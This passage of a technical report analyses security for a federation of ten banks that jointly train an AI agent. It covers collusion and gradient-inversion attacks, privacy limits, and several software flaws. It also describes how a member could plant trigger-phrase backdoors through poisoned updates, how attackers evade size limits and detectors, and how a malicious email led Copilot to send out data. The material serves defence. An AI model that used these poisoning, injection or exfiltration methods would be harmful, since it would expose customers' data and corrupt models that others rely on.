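A malicious server can get around the masks without breaking them. Sami and colleagues had the server send the doctored adapter weights only to the target member and zeros to everyone else. The other members then returned zero gradients, so the sum was the target's gradient. In simulations with 25 to 100 members, the server recovered every token of 16-token texts and about 80 per cent of the tokens in 32-token texts. Adding members made no difference. The banks could stop this attack by comparing cryptographic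 fingerprints of the models they received, which would differ. They would have to compare them directly with one another, because a dishonest coordinator could tell each bank that its fingerprint was correct.

### The cohort attack

Kale describes an attack that works even if every bank receives the same model. The coordinator forms a cohort of Bank 6 and four colluding banks. The aggregator learns that the five updates sum to 13. The four colluders know that theirs sum to 10, so Bank 6's update must be 3. They can then try gradient inversion on it.

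The attack works without breaking the cryptography. A minimum cohort size of five does not prevent it either, because the members may not be independent. An attacker who can register several fake members needs no real accomplices, so the coordinator also has to check who is behind each member.

Kale suggests choosing cohorts from a random seed that the coordinator commits to in advance, so that it cannot pick them by hand. This helps less in a small federation than in a large one. If the coordinator draws five of the ten banks at random and four banks collude, the cohort will consist of those four and Bank 6 in one round out of 252 on average. Over 100 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is about 33 per cent, and the chance that the four isolate at least one of the six honest banks is about 91 per cent. If all ten banks take part in every round, the four can work out only the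 sum of the other six updates, and isolating one bank would take nine colluding banks.

### Limiting what the result reveals

Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on one protected unit, such as a record, a customer or a bank. Let M be the training procedure, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one such unit, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure satisfies differential privacy with the parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if

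Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of datasets and every S. When ε is close to 0, the procedure is almost equally likely to produce a given model whether or not it used the unit. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions.

A promise of differential privacy means little without the value of ε. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a customer's record was in the training data. If δ is 0, seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most 73 per cent when ε is 1, and to at most 99.97 per cent when ε is 8.

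Members or the aggregator provide this protection by clipping updates and adding noise. An update of (3, 4) has a length of 5, so clipping it to a maximum length of 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). The noise must be large enough to hide the biggest change one unit could cause. Without clipping, that change would have no limit, so no fixed amount of noise could hide it.

Sami and colleagues found that clipping gradients to 1 defeated their attack on one of their older models. Adding noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 did not defeat it, and neither did zeroing the smallest values, even when that removed 99 per cent of them. Chen, Luo and colleagues clipped the gradients and varied the noise. With a noise multiplier of 0.01 (the noise's standard deviation divided by the clipping limit), the model remained useful, but their attack recovered almost everything. The attack largely failed once the multiplier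 reached a threshold between 1 and 2 (the paper's text and table give different values), but that much noise made the model unusable.

In that second experiment, the server adds the noise to the combined gradients. It would have seen them without noise, so this cannot protect the members from the server. Kale calls this central differential privacy and notes that it requires trust in whoever adds the noise. In local differential privacy, each member adds enough noise to protect its own update, which can make the model less useful. Distributed differential privacy is a compromise in which each member adds a small share of the noise, and the shares together provide the required amount.

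### Noise when members collude

The distributed version depends on members keeping their noise secret. Suppose five members each supply a fifth of the noise variance, and four of them collude. The four can subtract their own updates and noise from the sum, which leaves the fifth member's update protected by only a fifth of the planned variance. In the cohort attack, the four banks would get 3 plus this remaining noise instead of exactly 3.

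If four of the five members collude, only one fifth of the planned noise variance still protects the other member. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so it falls to about 45 per cent of the planned amount. For small values of ε, a standard formula for normally distributed noise makes ε inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so a planned ε of 0.4 would become about 0.9. To keep the planned protection against four colluding members, each member would have to supply the full variance alone. If all five were honest, the sum would then contain five times the necessary variance, which would make the model less accurate.

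### Many rounds and many records

Each training round reveals a little more about the training data. The simplest calculation adds up the ε of each round, so 100 rounds at 0.1 give a total of 10. A tighter calculation gives about 5.9 if the banks accept an additional δ of 1 in 100,000. Kale requires training to stop or be reauthorised once the total reaches the agreed budget. Banks with very different customers may use up the budget sooner, because differences in their data slow training and so require more rounds.

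The guarantee also depends on what counts as a protected unit. Suppose it protects each record with an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0. The limit for a group of records is ε times the number of records, so a customer with 50 records gets a limit of 5. Bank 6, with 10,000 records, gets a limit of 1,000, which is practically no protection. An outsider might be unable to tell whether one forged passport was in the data, but could still learn that Bank 6 had received many forgeries. For agent systems, Kale considers it often more relevant to protect users or whole members than individual records.

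Member-level protection is much less practical for ten banks than for a federation of phones, because the noise needed to protect a whole member stays the same however many members there are. If each bank clips its update to a length of 1, the sum of the ten has a length of at most 10. A single rank-8 adapter in the earlier example contains 65,536 numbers, so a noise multiplier of 2 adds noise with a total length of about 2 × √65,536, or 512. The noise in one round is therefore at least 50 times as long as the useful signal. With 10,000 members, the signal could be as long as 10,000, while the noise would still be about 512.

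Even a sound privacy calculation can make people overconfident. Kale cites research in which clipping and noise protected deep models less well than shallow ones at usable privacy budgets. He also cites reconstruction attacks that account for clipping. He recommends treating differential privacy as a measured reduction in risk, not as a guarantee that nobody can invert an update.

### What the finished model reveals

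Secure aggregation hides the updates during training, but it doesn't control who may query the trained model. An employee at Bank 1 who has no access to Bank 8's database can still ask the shared model thousands of questions, and secure aggregation doesn't protect the answers. Strict confidentiality labels would protect them, but would also stop most of the banks from using the model.

A model may have memorised parts of its training data and be able to reproduce them. In an extraction attack, somebody has the model write large amounts of text, then searches the text for names, numbers and other personal details.

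In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Models tend to give higher probability to text they were trained on, so the attacker can compare the probability the shared model gives the record with the probability a similar model trained on other data gives it. The answer alone can be damaging. For example, if banks trained the model only on suspected fraud cases, a customer's presence in the data reveals that the customer was suspected.

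Kale expects this risk to grow with small cohorts, rare features and repeated rounds. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) adds that attackers can exploit differences between members' data. For example, if only Bank 8 serves fishing companies, an attacker who finds signs of them in the model can infer that they came from Bank 8.

*SecureGate* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) measured extraction and a related kind of inference in simulated federations. In the main tests, ten organisations each trained two adapters, one on original text and one on a copy in which a program had masked the personal details. In the inference attack, the attacker took a sentence with a personal detail missing and chose, from a list of 50 candidates, the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would succeed 2 per cent of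 the time.

The table gives the range across the ten organisations for documents from the European Court of Human Rights.

| Model | Correct guess, original text | Correct guess, masked text | Details extracted, original text | Details extracted, masked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 18–28% | 1–6% | 13–19% | 1–7% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 57–84% | 2–7% | under 0.2% | 0% |
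| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 34–51% | 1–10% | 10–17% | up to 1% |

Gemma rarely wrote out a personal detail on its own, but when given a list of candidates, it identified the right one more often than the other two models. A bank that only checked whether a model writes out customer records would have judged Gemma the safest of the three. The attack requires a shortlist that includes the right answer, but a colleague or competitor can often make one.

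Masking removed most of the leakage, but not all of it. With Qwen, the adapter trained on masked text produced fewer personal details, but a larger share of them were genuine (3 to 12 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for the adapter trained on original text).

### Giving each user only part of a model

Shaaban and Elmahallawy use the two adapters to control access. The organisations share only the adapter trained on masked text. Each keeps the other adapter private and combines it with the final shared one so that its authorised staff can get detailed answers. A user proves authorisation by putting a secret key, which is a special token, before the question. A small neural network uses the model's internal representation of the key to select an adapter.

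On a version of Llama with 1 billion weights, the inference attack succeeded about 4 per cent of the time without a valid key. With the key, it succeeded about 29 per cent of the time on average across the ten organisations, although the paper gives the average as 25.2 per cent. A further test used separate keys for court documents and for restaurant and shop reviews. The attack on court documents succeeded in 20 per cent of cases with the right key, 4.9 per cent with the key for reviews and 2.4 per cent with no valid key. The network selected the correct adapter every time, and the extra step lengthened each answer by about 13 per cent.

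However, the network learns which adapter to choose, so a perfect score in tests does not rule out an unusual input that makes it choose wrongly. Shaaban and Elmahallawy also acknowledge that security depends on keeping the key's representation secret and unique. Since a key is either right or wrong, an ordinary program could compare it with a stored value and load the matching adapter, so that the wording of the question could not influence the choice.

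The strongest protection between banks in this design is simply that Bank 6's detailed adapter never leaves Bank 6, so Bank 4 has no copy to unlock. The shared adapter does leave, and it is only as safe as the masking of its training data. If the program that finds personal details misses a customer's name, the name goes into that data.

Other designs keep all the knowledge in one model and try to make the model respect permissions:

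- Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, in *sudoLLM*, add a subtle signal about the user to each query and train the model to reveal sensitive information only if the signal indicates an authorised user.
- *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and steers the model's internal activity towards answers that the user's permissions allow.
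- *Permit* (2026) also intervenes in the model's internal representations.

According to the second of these papers, nobody can cleanly separate privileged knowledge in a model's weights from its general abilities without degrading the model. If that is right, the restricted information stays in the weights, and the controls only make it less likely to appear. Such controls can be useful when somebody else runs the model and people use it as a service. They are much weaker between members of a federation, because each bank receives a copy of the weights. Bank 4 could run its copy without the steering, or give it the signal that identifies an authorised user.

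Training a separate model for each access level avoids this problem but gives each model less to learn from. *DOMBA* (2024) found that this can make the models substantially less useful. It instead combines two models trained on different restricted documents, so that the combined probability of a word cannot rise far above the lower of the two models' probabilities. If one model gives a secret name a probability of 0.9 because it saw the name in training, and the other gives it 0.01, the name remains unlikely. Ordinary arithmetic outside the models imposes this limit. The bank or service provider must therefore keep the two models away from users, who could otherwise query each one separately.

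Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, warn that an organisation's access controls can break down completely when one model trained on separated data serves people with different rights. They fine-tune models on data divided into domains, such as finance and healthcare, and apply the organisation's access rules to the answers. These domains do not distinguish between roles within them, so a bank would need finer divisions to separate a clerk from an auditor who both work in finance. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, add that the risk increases when a fine-tuned model also retrieves company documents, because confidential information can then reach the wrong user from either the training data or the retrieved documents.

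### Access control for shared memory

Written memories are easier to control than weights because each one remains a separate item. The coordinator or the receiving bank can attach a list of permitted readers to every entry. When a clerk at Bank 4 asks a question, ordinary code first removes the entries the clerk is not allowed to read, then searches the rest. The language model never receives the forbidden entries, so no wording of the question can make it reveal them.

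These permissions can also change at any time. If the clerk moves to another department, the code applies the new rights at the next search. Removing what a trained model has learned is much harder.

When the coordinator's model combines entries into one lesson, only people who may read all of those entries should be able to read the lesson. Suppose clerks and auditors may read one entry, and auditors and managers may read another. Only auditors should be able to read a lesson that combines the two. The system must also record which entries each lesson came from. If Bank 7 later withdraws an entry, the code must find every lesson that contains information from that entry and either block or rewrite it.

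The code has to check what agents write as well as what they read. An agent that has helped a manager may save a summary in a store that clerks can search. That summary needs the same restrictions as the information the agent used to write it. This follows the old confidentiality rule against copying secrets into public files. A filter can't remove text that an agent has already put into an email or its private notes.

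### Secrets assembled from permitted answers

Even perfect control of every model and memory may not stop someone from combining permitted answers from different agents to infer data they were never granted. In an example by Ko and colleagues, a contractor works out a salary from two such answers.

Averages can reveal a secret in the same way. Suppose a bank keeps individual salaries confidential but lets its agents give averages for groups of at least four people. A user asks the payroll agent for the average salary in a team of five and learns that it is 62,000. The user then asks a budgeting agent for the average among the four engineers in the team, which is 55,000. The fifth person, the manager, must earn

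5 × 62,000 − 4 × 55,000 = 90,000

This attack uses the same subtraction as the cohort attack, but on answers instead of updates. A minimum group size doesn't prevent it, just as a minimum cohort size doesn't prevent the cohort attack, because two groups can both meet the minimum and differ by only one person.

Noise would help here too. If each agent adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1,000 to its average, the user's estimate of the manager's salary has a standard deviation of about 6,400, because the calculation multiplies one error by 5 and the other by 4. But a user who can ask both questions 100 times and average the answers reduces this to about 640. To prevent this, the agents would have to give the same noisy answer to a repeated question, or jointly track how much each user has already learned.

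The person who combines the answers may not be entitled to any of them. In *Agentic AI Security* (2025), Chhabra, Datta and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that let a malicious email make the assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. An outsider could use such a flaw to make an employee's agent collect the answers. Agents may also be too willing to answer one another. Chhabra and colleagues cite tests by Lupinacci and colleagues in which 94 per cent of agents were vulnerable to planted instructions and all were vulnerable to attacks that exploited trust between agents.

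A single bank could fairly easily keep a combined record of its users' questions and the answers they received. With ten banks, each keeping its own logs, somebody would have to collect this information for every user. The combined record would contain confidential information from all ten banks, and they would have to decide who could read it.

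## Can the federated learning software itself be taken over?

The ways of getting data described so far work even when the federation's software runs as designed. An attacker may not need them if the software has an ordinary security flaw. Someone who breaks into the server can copy or replace the shared model without poisoning any training data.

A mistake in any of several parts of the software can give an outsider or a junior user control of the server or of a member's site. These parts are the web dashboard where administrators manage the members, the system through which researchers submit training jobs, the code that decodes messages between the server and the members, and the certificate checks they use to identify one another. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a named party.

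### Three flaws in NVIDIA FLARE

NVIDIA FLARE is an open-source framework for federated learning. In April 2026, NVIDIA disclosed three flaws that affect every version before 2.7.2. According to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026), a copy of NVIDIA's notice, updating to version 2.7.2 or later fixes all three.

The most severe flaw, CVE-2026-24178, is in the dashboard, which a project administrator can use to invite organisations and collect details of their sites, according to NVIDIA's *Security FAQ*. MITRE's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, *CVE-2026-24178* (2026), describes an authorisation bypass that requires no login. In this class of flaw, a service looks up a record by an identifier that the requester supplies, but doesn't check whether the requester may use that record. For example, an online shop has this flaw if customers can open a stranger's order by changing the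 order number.

MITRE lists privilege escalation, altered data, disclosure and code execution among the possible results. An attacker who gained the administrator's rights might also be able to admit fake banks and use them as the accomplices in a cohort attack.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-24186, is in how FLARE decodes messages. To send an object such as a model update, a program turns it into bytes, which the receiver uses to rebuild it. In some formats, the message names the type of object to rebuild, and the receiver loads the code for that type. If the receiver accepts any name, the sender can influence which code runs. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.2* acknowledges that FLARE failed to check the name, so authenticated participants could run their own code on the aggregation server. The new version accepts only types on an approved list, which developers can extend.

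Bank 3 would meet the login requirement simply by being a member. Its right to submit updates could then become control of the aggregator.

The third flaw, CVE-2026-24204, is a path traversal, which lets a user request files outside the directory they are allowed to use. Cybersecurity Help's *Path traversal in NVIDIA FLARE SDK* (2026) warns that a remote user could read arbitrary files on the system. The attacker needs a low-privileged login and cannot change anything through this flaw alone, but one of the files might contain a password or key. NVIDIA's release notes describe a fix, apparently for this flaw, that restricts requests to a file-retrieval component to the permitted directory.

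NVIDIA has continued to strengthen the software. Its *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* mentions safer decoding, stricter checks on file paths and further protection for the dashboard, but does not name individual flaws. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (September 2026) concerns a different NVIDIA product. There may be other FLARE bulletins, so operators still need to check NVIDIA's own list.

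### Unsafe decoding keeps returning

*NVIDIA Nvflare* on stack.watch lists three similar flaws in FLARE from 2022, all involving unsafe decoding and all exploitable by an attacker without privileges. Two arose from Pickle, a Python format that can run code while it rebuilds an object, and the third from an unsafe way of loading configuration files. One of the Pickle flaws was in the module that transported the credentials of the certificate authority, which vouches for everyone's identity. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in versions 2.1.2 and 2.1.4.

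NVIDIA describes FOBS, its own message format, as a secure alternative to Pickle, but FOBS failed in 2026 because its decoder, like Pickle's, could load code that the sender chose. The 2022 flaws are listed under "Nvflare" and the 2026 flaws under "FLARE SDK", so a bank that searches for only one name may miss a warning.

FedML, another federated learning framework, also has a decoding flaw. GCVE (2026), a public database of flaws, lists it as CVE-2026-5536. The flaw is in FedML's message server, in versions up to 0.8.9, and an attacker can exploit it remotely. The developers received an early warning but did not respond.

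It is unclear whether a fix now exists. OSV's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026) lists the versions last known to be affected but does not confirm that any later version is safe. FedML also has a path traversal flaw, CVE-2026-5535, for which GCVE reports a published exploit and again no response from the developers. A bank that uses FedML would have to inspect the code or keep the message server away from untrusted networks.

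File formats that can hold only numbers and their arrangement avoid much of the problem. FLARE 2.7.2 can transfer PyTorch and NumPy weights in one such format, safetensors, but still uses traditional methods for TensorFlow. A safe format protects the computer that opens the file, but it does not protect the agent that later runs the model from a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of valid numbers.

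### Severity scores and actual attacks

The dashboard flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, the decoding flaw 8.8 and the path traversal 6.5. These scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), version 3.1. For flaws like these three, the system adds two quantities and rounds the sum up to one decimal place:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × P × 0.85

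C, I and A measure the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 if the harm is high and 0 if there is none. P is 0.85 if the attacker needs no login and 0.62 if a low-privileged login is enough. The fixed factors represent an attack that works over a network, is not complicated and needs no action by a user.

| FLARE flaw | Login needed | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
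|---|---|---|---|---|
| dashboard | none | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 |
| message decoding | low-privileged | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 |
| path traversal | low-privileged | 2.84 | 3.60 | 6.5 |

The decoding flaw scores lower than the dashboard flaw only because exploiting it requires a login. The lower score makes sense for a service where the main threat is outsiders. But when the threat is the federation's own members, every potential attacker already has a login, so the banks should treat the two flaws as equally severe.

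The severity score does not count attacks, and it depends on the version of the scoring system. *CVE-2026-5536* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives FedML's decoding flaw 6.9 ("medium") under version 4.0 and 7.3 ("high") under version 3.

The United States Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) entered "none" under exploitation for all three FLARE flaws and for FedML's decoding flaw. However, it assessed FLARE's dashboard and decoding flaws on 29 April, one day after their publication, so attackers had had little time to use them. More recently, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026) reported no known exploitation of FedML's decoding flaw by 29 October and found no exploit code for it in two large public collections.

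Another measure, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will observe a flaw being exploited within the next 30 days. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24178* gives about 0.6 per cent for FLARE's dashboard flaw. This low probability is compatible with the score of 9.8, which describes how bad a successful attack would be.

Attackers have exploited other machine learning software:

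- Ray spreads computing work across machines. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* reports that CISA found attackers exploiting a flaw that had been public since November 2025.
- MLflow keeps track of machine learning experiments. Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, describes a flaw that let attackers send requests to internal systems through the MLflow server and steal credentials. The server acted as a confused deputy, because it could reach systems that the attackers could not.
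- MONAI Label helps clinicians to annotate medical images. The security company behind Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) reports that CISA has added a flaw in it to the agency's list of exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw lets people without a login write files anywhere on the server.

These three cases show that attackers are interested in this kind of software, but none of the three is a federated learning framework, so they don't show that anyone has broken into a federation. The Ray case also shows that attackers can target a flaw long after its disclosure, so there is reason to update even when nobody has reported an attack.

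### Training jobs as code

Even if the software has no flaws, joining a federation can mean running other people's code. Apheris, a company whose product uses FLARE, says that a FLARE job is a set of files that configure the training, including which components run where. A job may also contain custom code. NVIDIA's *Authorization* describes a rule in an early version of FLARE that let each organisation allow or forbid such code at its site.

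Training code has to read the records that the banks joined a federation to protect. NVIDIA's FAQ states that only model weights leave an institution, but the job determines what those weights contain. A researcher at Bank 1 who may submit jobs but has no login at Bank 6 could submit one that copies Bank 6's customer records into the numbers it returns as an update. The rank-8 adapter mentioned earlier takes up 76.3 MB per round, which is enough space for more than eight million nine-character passport numbers. The update would still be the expected size and would look ordinary to a firewall.

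Clipping would not reliably destroy the hidden records, because it shrinks all the numbers by the same factor. Enough noise would destroy them if Bank 6 added it where the job could not interfere. NVIDIA states that a site can require privacy filters on every outgoing update and that the site's rules override the job's settings. But the site's filters run before the job's own. If a job could supply its own filter code, that code would handle the update last and might put the records back. Bank 6 should therefore forbid custom filters or add a final filter that runs outside the job.

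A bank can also restrict what a job may compute. In an example from Apheris, the organisation that holds the data permits only two named functions, which appear to calculate maximum values. Even a maximum can reveal private data, since the highest balance in a column belongs to one customer. FLARE can also check a job for unsafe components before they run, but somebody has to decide which components count as unsafe.

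### What a compromised coordinator cannot override

If an intruder takes over the coordinator, the banks must rely on controls at their own sites. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the central server cannot override a site's decisions about who may do what there. NVIDIA's *Federated Authorization* describes rules based on the user's name or organisation. For instance, Bank 6 could accept jobs only from its own staff and one named researcher at the company that runs the exchange.

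The table shows how this division of control applies to the ten banks, assuming the software at each bank has no exploitable flaw.

| Control | Who controls it | What an intruder at the coordinator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| rules on who may run jobs | each bank | impersonate an approved user, given a false certificate or stolen key |
| privacy filters | each bank | send a job whose code works around them |
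| signatures on jobs | the submitter signs, each bank checks | withhold a job or resend an old one |
| isolation and limits on datasets | each bank | misuse the data that the job is allowed to read |
| firewall | each bank | receive whatever the job hides in its update |
| certificates | the project administrator | issue false ones, if the intruder also obtains the administrator's signing key |
| cohorts and the released model | the coordinator | choose both |

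Certificates are the weak point in local authorisation. Bank 6 can name a trusted researcher in its rule, but the software relies on certificates to check that a request really comes from that person. NVIDIA's *Identity Security* describes a central tool that creates everyone's certificates and private keys, then packs them into signed startup kits. The server's kit goes to the project administrator, and each member's kit goes to an administrator at that organisation. This separates the roles, but whoever runs the tool could keep copies of the keys.

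FLARE 2.8.0 lets members create their private keys and keep them on their own systems. The project administrator still approves the certificates and controls the root certificate, on which all the others depend. Somebody who took over this role could issue a new certificate in the researcher's name. The ten banks should therefore keep the root certificate's signing key off the coordinator and have somebody outside the company that runs the exchange control it. Bank 6 could also require users to log in through its own authentication system, which FLARE supports.

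The submitter can sign a job's files with a private key, so that Bank 6 can detect any change an intruder makes as the job passes through the coordinator. Bank 6 must check the signature itself before it runs anything, because a compromised coordinator could report that an altered job had passed. The signature should also cover the job's purpose and expiry date, so that nobody can reuse an old job that its author has withdrawn. A valid signature doesn't show that a job is harmless, since Bank 3 could sign a malicious one with its own key.

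Isolation limits the damage from such a job. A job that runs as an ordinary program on Bank 6's server can usually open every file that FLARE can open. FLARE 2.8.0 can also run each job in a separate container, a restricted environment with its own view of the file system, and give it only the datasets for its study. A job about identity checks then could not read the bank's loan files, though it could still read identity documents. NVIDIA does not require members to use containers, so each bank has to opt in. Bank 6 should also block the job from connecting to the bank's account system, because malicious code could otherwise try to reach that system from inside the bank.

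NVIDIA goes too far in arguing that local control ensures that "no single point of compromise can affect the entire system". Local rules can stop an intruder at the coordinator from running an unapproved job at Bank 6, but every bank still accepts and installs new models from the coordinator. The banks also run the same framework, so one flaw in the members' software could expose every bank until it installs the fix.

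## Can harmful updates be caught if updates must stay hidden?

Secure software does not stop Bank 3 from sending a poisoned update through the proper channel. The obvious defence is for the aggregator to examine each update and leave out any that look suspicious, but secure aggregation lets it see only the sum. If ten hidden values add up to 109, the aggregator can't tell whether every bank sent 10.9 or whether nine sent about 1 and the tenth sent 100.

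Kale concludes that no single mechanism can fully provide both privacy and inspection, and describes three ways to handle the conflict. A federation can put privacy first and check only the combined update and the finished model. It can put inspection first and let a trusted component see individual updates. Or it can use a hybrid that verifies some property of each update without revealing the rest. The task configuration must record the choice, and Kale recommends that the members also state how much poisoning risk remains.

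Banks have reason to hide their individual updates, because an aggregator could reconstruct customers' details from them, and leaked details cannot be taken back. But a check on only the combined update may detect a problem without identifying which bank caused it.

Inspection makes more sense when a poisoned agent could do more damage than a leaked update. Ten banks can also choose an inspector together and bind it by contract, which millions of phone owners cannot do. But the inspector then holds every bank's updates and becomes a target for attackers. A hybrid gives no one that much access, but it can check only properties that can be defined and verified with a practical amount of computation.

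### Combining rules that resist extreme values

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme values cannot dominate. Suppose nine honest banks want to change one weight by 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.4, which gives an average of 1. Bank 3 sends 100. The average of all ten values is then (9 + 100)/10, or 10.9. Three common rules give much better results:

- The median is the middle value, or the average of the middle two if the number of values is even. Here it is 1.05. It stays within the honest range as long as fewer than half of the members are malicious.
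- The trimmed mean drops an agreed number of values at each end and averages the rest. If it drops one at each end, the result is again 1.05. The number dropped at each end must be at least the number of malicious members.
- Krum selects one complete update that lies close to many others. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of members and f the assumed number of attackers, then picks the update with the smallest total. Here it picks a value between 0.9 and 1.1. Its guarantee requires n to be at least 2f + 3, so ten banks could tolerate three attackers.

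An attacker can avoid sending extreme values. Bank 3 could send 1.4, as an honest bank did, instead of 100. The median and the trimmed mean would still be 1.05, so the attack would shift both results just as far.

An attacker can shift the median further when honest banks differ more. Suppose the nine honest values are −3, −2, −1 and so on to 5. Their average and median are still 1, but if Bank 3 sends 5, the median rises to 1.5. The shift is ten times as large as before, although Bank 3 has again stayed within the honest range. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also identify differences between members' data as undermining robust aggregation. Robust aggregation can also suppress useful knowledge. If only Bank 8 serves fishing companies, the median may discard what it has learned about them.

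All three rules have to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) explain in *RoFL* that applying such rules to hidden updates would require general-purpose cryptography that is too resource-intensive to be practical. They therefore studied a simpler rule that limits the size of each update.

### What a size limit achieves

The size of an update usually means its norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. If no update's norm may exceed C and all ten banks have equal weight, Bank 3 can move the average by at most C/10 in one round. Over 100 rounds, it can move the model by up to 10C if it takes part every time and always pushes in the same direction. The other banks' updates may counteract this, but only if their own data corrects the behaviour that Bank 3 is teaching.

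Lycklama and colleagues tested such limits in two simulated federations that classified images. One recognised handwritten digits and had 3,383 members, with 30 taking part in each round. The other classified photographs and had 100 members, with 40 taking part in each round. Without a limit, a single attacker could plant a backdoor in one round by enlarging its update 30 or 100 times, as in model replacement. A suitable limit prevented this, even when the attacker used any of three methods designed to work within the limit.

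An attacker that took part in every round had more success. The limit still stopped backdoors that affected common inputs, such as ordinary sevens, because honest members kept training the model on the correct answer. It did not stop backdoors for rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style. Those backdoors reached 50 per cent accuracy after about 75 rounds with digits and 500 with photographs. Adding an artificial pattern to common images made them behave like rare ones, and the attack became much more effective.

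The phrase that Bank 3 uses to trigger account freezes would be a similar pattern. If no honest bank has a file containing the phrase, the honest banks' training is unlikely to correct the agent's response to it. Lycklama and colleagues argue that few attackers could take part often enough to carry out such a slow attack, but their argument applies only to large federations that choose members at random.

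The banks would also have to choose C carefully. A high limit leaves room for attacks, while a low one shrinks honest updates and slows training. Honest updates usually become smaller as training progresses, so a limit that works at the start may be too high later. Lycklama and colleagues had good results setting the limit at 1.5 times the median length that members report, so a median of 0.4 would give a limit of 0.6. Members could lie about their lengths, but false reports from a minority have limited effect on the median.

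A size limit also reduces the advantage of editing an update directly. Bank 3 might then do little better by editing its update than by running the agreed training program on doctored data, though doctored data can still plant a backdoor.

### Why adapters need their own analysis

A limit is harder to interpret when members send LoRA adapters, because averaging the factors B and A separately does not give the average of their products. If Bank 1 sends B = 1 and A = 1, and Bank 2 sends B = 3 and A = 3, averaging the factors gives 2 × 2 = 4, but the average of the products is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. Secure aggregation produces the same error if members submit the factors, because it just adds the numbers it receives.

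Because of this error, a cap on the factors doesn't directly cap a member's effect on the model. Suppose the averaged A is 5 and Bank 3 may change its own B by up to 1. Bank 3 can then move the averaged B by 0.1, which moves the combined update by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the averaged A is 50, the same change in B moves the combined update by 5. Bank 3's influence therefore depends on what the other banks send, and Bank 3 can increase it by also changing its own A.

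A detector that compares factors can also give misleading results. The pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both multiply to a change of 6, yet they point in opposite directions and average to zero. Banks that start each round from the same adapter are unlikely to end up with factors this different, but a test on the factors still doesn't directly measure the change to the model.

If every bank freezes the same A, they avoid the averaging error, and the combined change is proportional to the averaged B. The banks can then calculate how a limit on B affects the model. If they instead submitted the multiplied-out update for the 4,096 by 4,096 table in the earlier example, they would have to hide and check 256 times as many numbers as in a rank-8 adapter.

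### Looking for members that agree too much

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prioritises inspection by letting the aggregator see every update, but none of the training data. It assumes that fewer than half of the members are malicious. FedGraph looks for suspicious agreement between updates, whereas many defences look for an update that differs from the rest. Attackers who train the same backdoor share a goal, while honest members' data pulls their updates in different directions.

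FedGraph compares the directions of every pair of updates and links two members if their similarity exceeds 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. It then describes each member by its number of links, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else in the network. A clustering program looks for a majority of members with similar descriptions, and the aggregator ignores the rest. In one example with ten members, the four attackers were all linked to each other, while the six honest members had no links.

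Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph in simulated federations of ten members that trained adapters for language models with about 7 billion weights. In most tests, four members were malicious and had poisoned half of their data. The table shows the average detection results for five attacks meant to make a Llama 2 model give hostile answers. FLAME and FreqFed are earlier defences that also group similar updates.

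| Defence | Malicious updates detected | Honest updates wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| FedGraph | 95.5% | 2.3% |
| FreqFed | 23.3% | 51.7% |
| FLAME | 15.9% | 49.5% |

These attacks succeeded in 44 to 92 per cent of triggered trials with ordinary averaging, and in none with FedGraph. But the paper's claim that FedGraph consistently keeps attack success below 10 per cent is too broad. On the same model, one attack against the model's refusals still succeeded in 21 per cent of trials, and one that made it refuse ordinary requests succeeded in 18 per cent. In a sentiment test, the wrong answer appeared in 29 to 50 per cent of triggered trials, but was about as common without the trigger, so these figures mostly reflect ordinary mistakes.

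FedGraph works much less well against a lone attacker, whose updates have no accomplices' updates to resemble. With one malicious member, it detected only 30 to 40 per cent of the malicious updates and rejected 8 to 14 per cent of the honest ones. Chen and colleagues point out that a lone attacker achieved little under ordinary averaging, with an average success rate of about 10 per cent. But the rate ranged from 0 to 37 per cent across the five attacks, so Bank 3 might still succeed with a well-chosen attack.

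More attackers did not always make detection easier. With three malicious members, FedGraph detected 17 per cent of the malicious updates in an attack triggered by a date, and the attack succeeded in 34 per cent of trials. Chen and colleagues also considered attackers who recruit fewer accomplices or poison less data, but did not test accomplices who deliberately make their updates less alike.

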